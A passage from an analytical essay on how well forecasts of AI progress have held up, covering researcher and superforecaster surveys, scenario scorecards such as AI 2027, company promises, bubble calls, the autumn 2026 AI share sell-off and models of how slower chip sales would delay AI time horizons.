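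Albright attributes this to steady trends in computing. By 1967 computers and communications were already becoming more capable and cheaper, and this continued for decades. A forecaster who expected cheaper computers could predict that businesses would use them everywhere, without foreseeing any particular machine. Forecasters had no similar trend for human hibernation.

The wording of the forecasts may also have helped. Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", so any of several technologies could have proved them right. Japanese experts similarly foresaw people using a network to book travel and consult distant databanks. But they also expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to cover almost every country by 2004. The judges marked that as unrealised because an alternative technology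 had replaced it. Forecasts of what computers would do for people were more likely to remain correct when the technology changed than forecasts of how computers would do it.

This is encouraging for planning around capability trends, because METR's time horizon measures what AI agents can do, regardless of their design. But there are two caveats.

The studies are not independent. They cover overlapping decades in which computing power kept getting cheaper, so in some ways they all reflect the same good luck. If chips had stopped improving in 1975, Albright would probably have found that computing forecasts did no better than the rest. Forecasters also have to recognise in advance which trends will last. Luu writes that the futurist Alvin Toffler had an "incredible knack" for calling a trend important just as it was about to stop.

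Second, some people extrapolate beyond what they have measured. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and within ten years would be growing by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it grew by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of the acceleration Kurzweil predicted. To get from 0.2 to 1 in a decade, the rate would have had to double about every four years.

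Kurzweil made a similar mistake about computers, where there really was an exponential trend. He looked mainly at the shape of the curve and expected growth to become even faster than exponential. Luu, who followed the chip industry at the time, recalls that engineers generally expected growth to slow, because they knew that a brief spurt in miniaturisation was temporary and that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

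The same distinction applies to time horizons. Someone who projects them two years ahead using METR's 131-day doubling time is assuming that a measured rate will continue. The claim that the doubling time will keep shrinking is bolder and needs evidence about what is causing the growth.

A two-year extrapolation is short for a series that began in 2019. A forecast of 2045 looks 19 years ahead, and under Fye and colleagues' 30% allowance it would count as correct if the event happened between about 2039 and 2051. Only about one long-range forecast in seven fell within its allowance. A funder who backs the ten-year theory because transformative AI is "due in 2045" is therefore relying on the kind of forecast that has been least accurate, although the project only needs AI to take longer than ten years, which is easier to predict correctly.

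"Transformative AI" is also a much vaguer term than "time horizon". METR can check whether an agent completes 2,000-hour tasks half the time, but people could easily disagree about whether AI has changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, just as they could have disagreed in 2000 about whether the world had "high-IQ machines".

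## How forecasts about AI have turned out

People who knew a lot about computers have been badly wrong about AI in both directions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1997, the year a computer beat the champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. A computer did so 19 years later.

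Many people who follow AI now think that benchmark scores have lately risen faster than forecast, while deployment (when people actually use AI for something) has come later than forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says roughly that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expect. If this pattern is real, planners can easily correct for it, so it's worth checking against the record.

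### Early optimism

Simon went further in 1965 and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' forecasts looked the same as non-experts', and the same as earlier forecasts that had already failed.

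If people always say human-level AI is "about twenty years" away, their answers contain no information about AI. But published forecasts probably exaggerate how optimistic people are, since someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years is less likely to publish a date.

### Researchers and superforecasters who expected too little

More recent surveys of researchers don't fit the twenty-year pattern. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

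| Survey | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year, just after ChatGPT's release. Researchers had evidently decided that their earlier dates were too late. The revision doesn't prove those dates wrong, because the event hasn't happened yet, but some smaller milestones have been reached. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023.

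The survey answers are also unstable. The 2023 survey asked some people about machines doing every task and others about every occupation being fully automated. The two events sound almost the same, but the forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. A planner should therefore take the direction of the change more seriously than the date.

The best test of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows how likely each group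 thought it was that AI would achieve what it did.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts predicted much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. These are only four questions, and the same advances in language models affected all of them, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. However, the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01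 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Combining everyone's answers made the forecast much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

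The institute has since put some of the same questions to a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the panel raised its expectations of how much AI would affect the world by 2040. As in the AI Impacts surveys, new evidence led people to expect larger effects.

### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

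People in the field also underestimate AI progress. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon was then just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of about 40 hours or more.

In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

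Cotra's January forecast was too low because it relied mainly on the trend from 2019 to 2025, in which time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. Extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case progress had sped up. Using METR's faster doubling time of 131 days, published that same month, would have given about 40 hours.

In November Faisal reported a horizon of about one work week, or 40 hours. The January forecast was therefore too slow, but the March correction now looks too fast. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in late November would grow to only about 52 hours by the end of December. METR has changed its tasks since March, so the comparison is rough. Still, a careful forecaster who had joined METR by then seems to have erred in both directions within two months.

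Other forecasts in the January post have done better. Cotra expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 over the year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's autumn model reached 166, close to the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. But the forecast for hard mathematics was too low. Cotra expected a model scoring 169 to get about 80% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, which implies a lower score on Tier 4. By September, AI had almost completely solved Tier 4.

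### People who already expected fast progress

Forecasters with short timelines have a different record. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
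|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

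The benchmark forecasts were good, though they were slightly easier to make than they look because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model had already reached 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench. The worst miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

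The forecasters did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated, whereas the usual story about hype would predict overestimates. The survey's starting figure was out of date, which explains some of the error. Even with a better figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, far below the actual $30 billion. Revenue had grown about 4.8 times in a year.

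Cotra took the same survey and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, guessing about $17 billion. Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025, which had time horizons reaching eight hours by August, was also too fast. So people inside the field sometimes overestimate benchmark progress, in some cases because they overcorrected for earlier underestimates.

#### AI 2027

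AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. It is unusually easy to check because it contains so many dated numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality was on schedule and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast as the scenario. The average pace across categories such as computing power, revenue and benchmarks was about 0.65.

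That average depends on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 0.75, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. METR's time horizons were at 1.04 against the main trajectory of the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 against the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Most readers would judge a forecaster by the published curve.

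Progress on SWE-bench was well behind the scenario, which forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

If the pace is *m*, an event that the scenario puts *n* months after its publication in April 2025 should happen *n/m* months after publication. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication, so at a pace of 0.65 it becomes the end of 2027 (21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months). The end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves its adjusted range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

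*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a regrading in August, put the pace at 70 to 90%. Some of the increase may come from the graders dropping the older benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow. They also acknowledged two clear misses: public concern about AI had not risen as predicted on the survey they used, and China did not appear to have merged its AI projects into a national effort.

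The graders wrote the scenario themselves, which is a reason for caution, but an outside check from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found reality only about a month behind it. By November 2026, Mowshowitz thought reality was several months ahead, citing METR's study of Anthropic. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR estimated a doubled pace, but that isn't quite the same measure, and the estimate's range is wide enough that reality could be ahead or behind. METR also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

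A more serious problem is that the scenario's most important claim, that automated research will lead to superintelligence within a year or two of starting, remains untested. Most of the predictions graded so far only extend existing trends by a year or so. Revenue and chips growing at 0.65 or 0.9 times the predicted pace provide little evidence about that claim. Even so, if the mechanism is right, progress a third slower than predicted would delay the outcome by only about 18 months, which matters for a two-year project but is not enough for a ten-year one.

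Other published scorecards are less informative. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

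The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is close to the scores of the futurists in earlier decades and just as hard to interpret without a baseline.

### Company promises

Companies have a much worse record than independent forecasters. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down their self-driving company, Argo AI. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities by 2019, but it didn't begin charging for rides until June 2022, and then only in San Francisco.

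A Chinese media account called Dongcha Beating tried to count such cases in *We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently* (Huxiu, December 2026). The study drew on industry rankings, stock exchange listings, databases of defunct companies and research reports. Its database covers 914 companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and 239 public promises or predictions with a target year, made by researchers, entrepreneurs and governments since 1958.

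People kept about 10% of these promises on time (13 of 124). They kept another 5 late and 17 partly, and had not kept the other 89 so far. The 13 are only 5% of all 239 promises, but the remaining 115 presumably include many that aren't due yet. In self-driving, companies had kept 6 of 95.

Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about self-driving cars, robotaxis and the Optimus robot, and kept 5 on time. His promises therefore have a large effect on these numbers. People are also more likely to remember and record a famous broken promise than a dull one that was kept, which would make the 10% too low.

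Huxiu suggests that when the industry promises something in three years, it will probably take ten or more. It bases this on unkept promises, which have been outstanding for a median of 3.7 times the promised period. But that figure excludes every promise that was kept, and the same delay produces a higher ratio for a shorter promise. A product promised in 2016 for 2018 and still undelivered in 2026 has a ratio of five, while a ten-year promise that is equally late has a ratio of less than two. The five promises kept late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised. A planner could reasonably double the time a company promises and remain doubtful, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that three years means ten.

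Forecasting skill aside, companies also have a reason to set these dates too early, because an ambitious date helps them raise money. The study itself makes this point, and adds that much of the research would never have been funded without such dates. They are therefore closer to advertising than to median forecasts.

#### Where the money went

The same database shows that after a promise failed, investors often abandoned one field of AI while continuing to invest in AI overall. Funding for business automation software fell by 86% in the two years after its 2021 peak, and funding for computer vision fell by 67% after 2020. But global private investment in AI, as measured by Stanford University's AI Index, hasn't halved in any year since 2013. It fell from $145 billion in 2021 to $104 billion in 2023, then reached $345 billion in 2025.

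Investment in self-driving even recovered. Companies in the database raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, adjusted for inflation. The second wave of funding was much more concentrated, with Waymo receiving 68% of the money raised since 2024.

The study describes this as capital moving between areas of AI without leaving the field. But it compares yearly totals and doesn't follow individual investors, so the people who stopped funding computer vision may not be the ones who funded language models. There has also been no general AI winter since 2013. In the one winter the study recognises, at the end of the 1980s, money and people left the field together, and attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

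AI's share of American venture capital rose from 35% in 2021 to 83% in 2026. Moving money between fields of AI is little protection if investors lose confidence in all of them at once.

### Bubble calls as forecasts

People who call AI a bubble are also making a forecast, but they seldom give it a date. Huxiu counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. People who give such warnings usually say that prices might fall at some point, which is nearly always true.

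A few calls were specific enough to check, at least roughly:

| Call | What it said | Prices afterwards | Capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Cahn, June 2024 | The bubble was reaching a tipping point; no date | Nvidia roughly doubled in value between August 2024 and October 2025 | FrontierMath rose from 2% to 41% by the end of 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, August 2024 | The bubble's collapse might be imminent | As above | As above |
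| Market fears, October 2025 | Companies were investing too much; no date | Fears faded in early 2026, but AI shares fell hard that autumn | The time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 40 in a year |
| An unnamed investor, April 2026 | The bubble would face its test in six months | AI shares fell hard in October and November | METR's trend continued |

The 2024 predictions of a crash were wrong about timing. Anyone who sold Nvidia in August 2024 expecting a crash missed a doubling in its price. Nvidia lost 46% of its value in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, but a share that has first risen by more than 85% is still above its old price after a fall of that size. The 2025 fears look more accurate, since prices did fall within about a year, though investors may not have been better off selling.

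Huxiu's *Silicon Valley's AI bubble is about to be tested* (2026) reported the investor's prediction in June, before anyone knew the result. The six-month period ran from late April to late October. On 28 October, Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had doubled, and its shares fell 12% that day, according to ifeng's *The great AI bubble debate* (2026). The timing was impressive, but so many people were warning of a bubble that somebody was likely to get the month right. The Huxiu article had already shortened the deadline to three weeks because SpaceX was about to list its shares, and that revision was wrong.

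Reassuring forecasts haven't been reliable either. In July 2026, Liu and Yang, analysts at the investment bank CICC, concluded in *How to monitor the AI bubble* that AI did not yet show the signs of a full bubble. A few months later, prices were falling sharply. That doesn't refute them, because a sharp fall isn't proof of a bubble, but their conclusion would not have warned investors. They argue more convincingly that since 2023 AI has gone through a repeating cycle in which investment grows, people worry about a bubble, a technical or commercial breakthrough calms them, and investment grows again.

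None of the price falls in the table came with a measured fall in capability. The post that predicted the bubble would burst by 2027 also predicted that a crash would leave AI labs short of money. Prices did fall within that time, but Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from its share listing in November.

### Whether the errors lean one way

The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate the speed of its deployment usually comes from comparing different groups. Superforecasters underestimated mathematics scores, while car companies were too optimistic about when they would sell driverless cars. The companies had a product to sell and the superforecasters did not, which may explain the difference. If the pattern is a fact about AI, it should also appear when the same people answer both kinds of question at the same time.

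There are three good comparisons of this kind, and none of them supports the hypothesis if revenue is the measure of deployment:

| Forecast for 2025 | Benchmarks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 421 people | About right, with two clearly too slow and one too fast | Much too slow |
| Cotra | Mostly too fast | Much too slow |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench too fast | Slightly too slow |

Supporters of the hypothesis could reasonably object that revenue is a poor measure of usefulness. Some Silicon Valley investors told Huxiu that they distrust revenue from start-ups whose customers are other AI start-ups, because that revenue may disappear if funding does. The survey's forecasters also overestimated how fast public concern about AI would grow, and AI 2027 overestimated how fast OpenAI's valuation would rise. But neither forecast was about deployment, and it would be selective to count every social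 forecast except the one about revenue.

Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard for its own employees is also often cited in this argument. It shows that benchmarks overstate how useful models are at work, but it is evidence of a forecasting error only if somebody predicted that the models would meet the standard by then.

People have been too optimistic about physical products such as driverless cars, robots and carbon-capture plants, especially when they were selling them. Software that customers can start using the same day has spread faster than even enthusiasts expected. On benchmarks, outsiders greatly underestimated progress in 2022. Insiders' forecasts for 2025 were about right or too high, and at least one well-informed insider's forecast for 2026 was too low.

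Cotra's January post provides another test. It also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue rate of $110 billion in December 2026. The time horizon has already exceeded the post's forecast. If revenue falls short, this will be the first clear case of one person underestimating capability and overestimating deployment in the same year. If revenue also exceeds the forecast, the hypothesis will have failed again.

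The people with the best short-term records so far don't agree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. A funder therefore can't choose between timelines of 2029 and 2045 by checking who was right about last year's benchmarks.

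## What a market crash does to AI progress

A market crash would delay transformative AI only if falling share prices made it harder for AI companies to raise money, the companies then bought fewer chips, and their models improved more slowly as a result. AI shares fell a long way in autumn 2026, so there is now good evidence about share prices, but only a little about financing and almost none about chip purchases or the pace of model improvement.

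### The autumn 2026 sell-off

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October. By 20 November it had fallen 11.6%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen 17.9%, and Nvidia had fallen 47.5%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Greenwood and colleagues counted an industry as having crashed only if its shares fell by at least 40%. Nvidia's fall exceeded that threshold, but the Nasdaq's was less than half of it.

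According to *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the sell-off began with doubts about whether the billions spent on AI would pay off. Other problems then made it worse. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a scandal. Credit was tightening, and voters in the midterm elections had overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on new data centres. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the American securities regulator was looking into Nvidia's accounting.

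Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time, and Bomey reports that the company raised its 2027 revenue forecast because of runaway demand for its chips.

On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares rose 33%, though they were still about 30% below their peak. The S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion it had lost. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reported new falls the next day.

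Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% on 4 December. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also just faced hostile questions from lawmakers because, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), some of the company's most advanced chips had ended up in China.

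Some of this was unrelated to progress in AI. Nvidia's value rose by a third when Huang got his job back, but his return didn't make any model more capable.

### Proofs during the sell-off

In the same weeks, AI solved several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 16 October, ten days after the market's peak, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Anthropic recounts in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Many results about which problems are hard for computers had relied on that hypothesis. Two days later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

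The day Huang returned, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The next day, as Nvidia's shares fell again, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization.

Prices and AI capability can move in opposite directions for at least seven weeks. Anyone who judged AI research progress by Nvidia's share price would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

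But it's far too early to conclude from the proofs that a crash leaves progress unharmed. The models that wrote them ran on chips that companies had ordered well before October. If a company cancels an order now, the chips it loses would have arrived some months later, and a model trained on them later still. Even a severe effect on capability might not be visible until 2028. It's also unclear whether the sell-off has reduced chip purchases at all. If it hasn't, the proofs only show that AI keeps improving when share prices fall and everything else stays the same, which few people would dispute.

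### Whether companies can keep buying chips

The largest buyers of AI chips used to be fairly well protected from investors' moods because they could pay out of their own earnings, but that protection is disappearing. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once that happens, these companies have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

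Smaller companies are more exposed. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, lost 12% of its value on 4 December. Borrowing was also expensive for everyone. Newsday put the yield on ten-year US government bonds at 5.01% and reported that most people expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected a major builder of AI infrastructure to announce by the following spring that it was cutting its spending (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). A cut by one company would be enough, so the result doesn't mean that fund managers expect total spending to fall. But it makes it more plausible that falling share prices will lead to fewer chip purchases.

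Growth in compute may slow even without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of their returns will build in stages, checking whether each stage earns money before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* mainly expects that current trends can continue to 2030, but it counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

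### Railways after 1845 and telecoms after 2000

The two crashes that people most often compare with AI both left a lot of useful infrastructure behind, but their timing differed in a way that matters for AI.

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. But most of the building came after the 1845 peak. Construction spending peaked in 1847, and the network grew from roughly 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to more than 6,000 five years later.

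Railway companies could keep building because of how they sold shares. An investor paid a small deposit and was legally bound to pay the rest in instalments when the company asked. These demands ruined many investors, but the companies got their money. The crash did eventually reduce construction. Companies opened more than 1,000 miles of line in 1848 and fewer than 300 in 1851, and they never built about a third of what Parliament had authorised.

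Telecoms companies did most of their building before the crash. They laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and American telecoms companies cut their capital spending by more than half. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt with assets it valued at $22 billion. A Singaporean company then bought a majority stake for $250 million.

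The internet kept growing because most of the fibre was still unused and the new owners could sell it cheaply. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in mid-2000 to 42% by early 2006.

Companies developing new equipment did badly in the telecoms crash. Nortel, one of the largest, cut about two-thirds of its staff. Engineers had been working on links that carried 40 gigabits a second when the crash came, and these did not come into wide use until the second half of the decade. The crash did little harm to adoption but seems to have delayed the next generation of technology, and that delay is the more relevant precedent for AI timelines.

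Like shareholders in the Victorian railways, AI companies have committed themselves to years of spending, in their case through contracts to buy chips and data centres. But a lender can renegotiate with a customer that can't pay, whereas the railway shareholders had few ways out.

Chips are also worse to be left with after a crash than track or fibre. A railway cutting lasts for more than a century, and engineers can increase the capacity of old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. By January 2026, Nvidia was getting most of its AI revenue from its new B300 chip and less than 10% from the H100, released only about three years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

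A three-year-old chip can still be useful. Companies replace old chips mainly because new ones do more work for the same electricity, so if a crash stopped them from buying new chips, they would keep using the old ones for longer. The buildings and power connections would also remain valuable. But while the web companies of 2006 could grow on a network that others had finished by 2001, the leading AI models of 2030 may need several times as many chips as existed in 2027, so someone would still have to buy more.

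### Installed compute if chip sales fall

Installed compute, the total computing power of AI chips in use, can rise quickly even while chip sales are falling. It keeps growing as long as companies add more chips than they retire.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales have grown at that rate for long enough, current sales are a fixed share of everything installed. Write K for installed compute today. Annual sales at today's rate are then

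ln(2.5) × K ≈ 0.92K

so a year of sales at today's level adds 92% of the existing stock. Two years add 183%. This gives the following multiples of today's installed compute:

| Chip sales, measured in computing power | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Stay at today's level | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Halve at once and stay there | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Even if chip sales halved tomorrow, installed compute would nearly double in two years. According to The Decoder, Epoch estimates that installed compute was more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. If that total has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, it is now about 35 million, and halved sales would add about 16 million a year.

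After two years of halved sales, installed compute would be less than a third of what it would have been with uninterrupted growth. The gap would keep widening because constant sales add the same amount of compute each year, while growing sales add an increasing amount.

Frozen sales are also a harsher assumption than frozen budgets, because a dollar usually buys more computing power each year. If it bought 30% more each year, companies with constant chip budgets would still buy more compute each year, and installed compute would grow 2.05-fold in one year and 3.4-fold in two.

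The calculation assumes that sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year, but they grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Less of today's stock therefore dates from before then, and current sales are a slightly larger share of it. Correcting for this raises the figure for one year of frozen sales from 1.92 to about 1.96.

It also leaves out retirements, which matter little at first. In a stock that has been growing this fast, chips more than three years old provide only about 6% of the computing power. If chips last five years, retirements would barely lower the two-year figure of 2.8 for frozen sales. They matter much more over a longer slump, because chips don't last as long as track or fibre. After five years of flat sales, companies would be retiring chips as fast as they bought them, and installed compute would stop growing at about 4.6 times today's level.

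The world's total computing power doesn't show how large a single training run can be. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If lenders cut the biggest and riskiest projects first, the largest training runs could be affected more than the total. A developer could partly protect those runs by cutting back elsewhere. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in one calculation that training runs use only a tenth of a developer's total research compute, with the rest going to experiments.

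Finally, the table does not account for better algorithms or for AI systems doing AI research. Either could keep capability growing after compute growth had slowed, and forecasters' models differ mainly on whether they would.

### How much timelines move

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence for governments, says that the computing power used for AI training has grown about fivefold a year, but that companies may sharply cut their AI investments if these don't produce enough revenue. Further gains would then depend more on algorithms.

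Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithms would not help as much as one might hope. In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Algorithmic progress therefore settles down to a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

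growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant estimated from past data. If compute growth halves, time horizons grow half as fast. Adding human researchers to the model changes this only slightly, to a fall of about 45% instead of 50%.

They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. Ten times as much training compute gave a time horizon a little under three times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that reflects diminishing returns, slower compute growth would cause longer delays than the main model predicts. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families.

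One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. It has AI reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. OpenAI was planning for continued growth, so a crash could cause longer delays.

The same rule gives an estimate of how chip sales affect the time horizon. This example starts with a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 131 days, and assumes that AI developers' compute grows in line with the world's installed compute. After two years, the time horizon is about 1,900 hours if chip sales keep growing, 360 hours if they stay flat, and 160 hours if they halve.

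Slumps usually end, though. If sales stay flat for two years and then resume growing 2.5-fold a year, a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, arrives in mid-2030 instead of late 2028. If sales halve for two years and then resume growing from that lower level, it arrives in mid-2031, a delay of about two and a half years. These are rough figures, and the first effects would come later than the formula implies because companies need time to turn chips into models.

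The model may be too strict. Chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023, yet time horizons have grown faster. Proportional growth would imply the opposite, though the leading developers' own compute may have grown faster than the world's. By design, the model also assumes that labour never limits progress, which rules out AI researchers making up for a shortage of chips.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption about what happens if compute stops growing. It models the period after AI has automated coding, and in it the speed of progress depends on how much compute researchers have, not on how fast that amount is growing. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed, so halving it cuts the speed by only about 29%. More capable models also make research more productive. At full speed, with compute doubling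 every six months, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in about 18 months. If research compute stopped growing at the start of that period, the same equations give about 32 months, a delay of about 14 months.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa takes a position between these two. Software efficiency, S, improves at the rate

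S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

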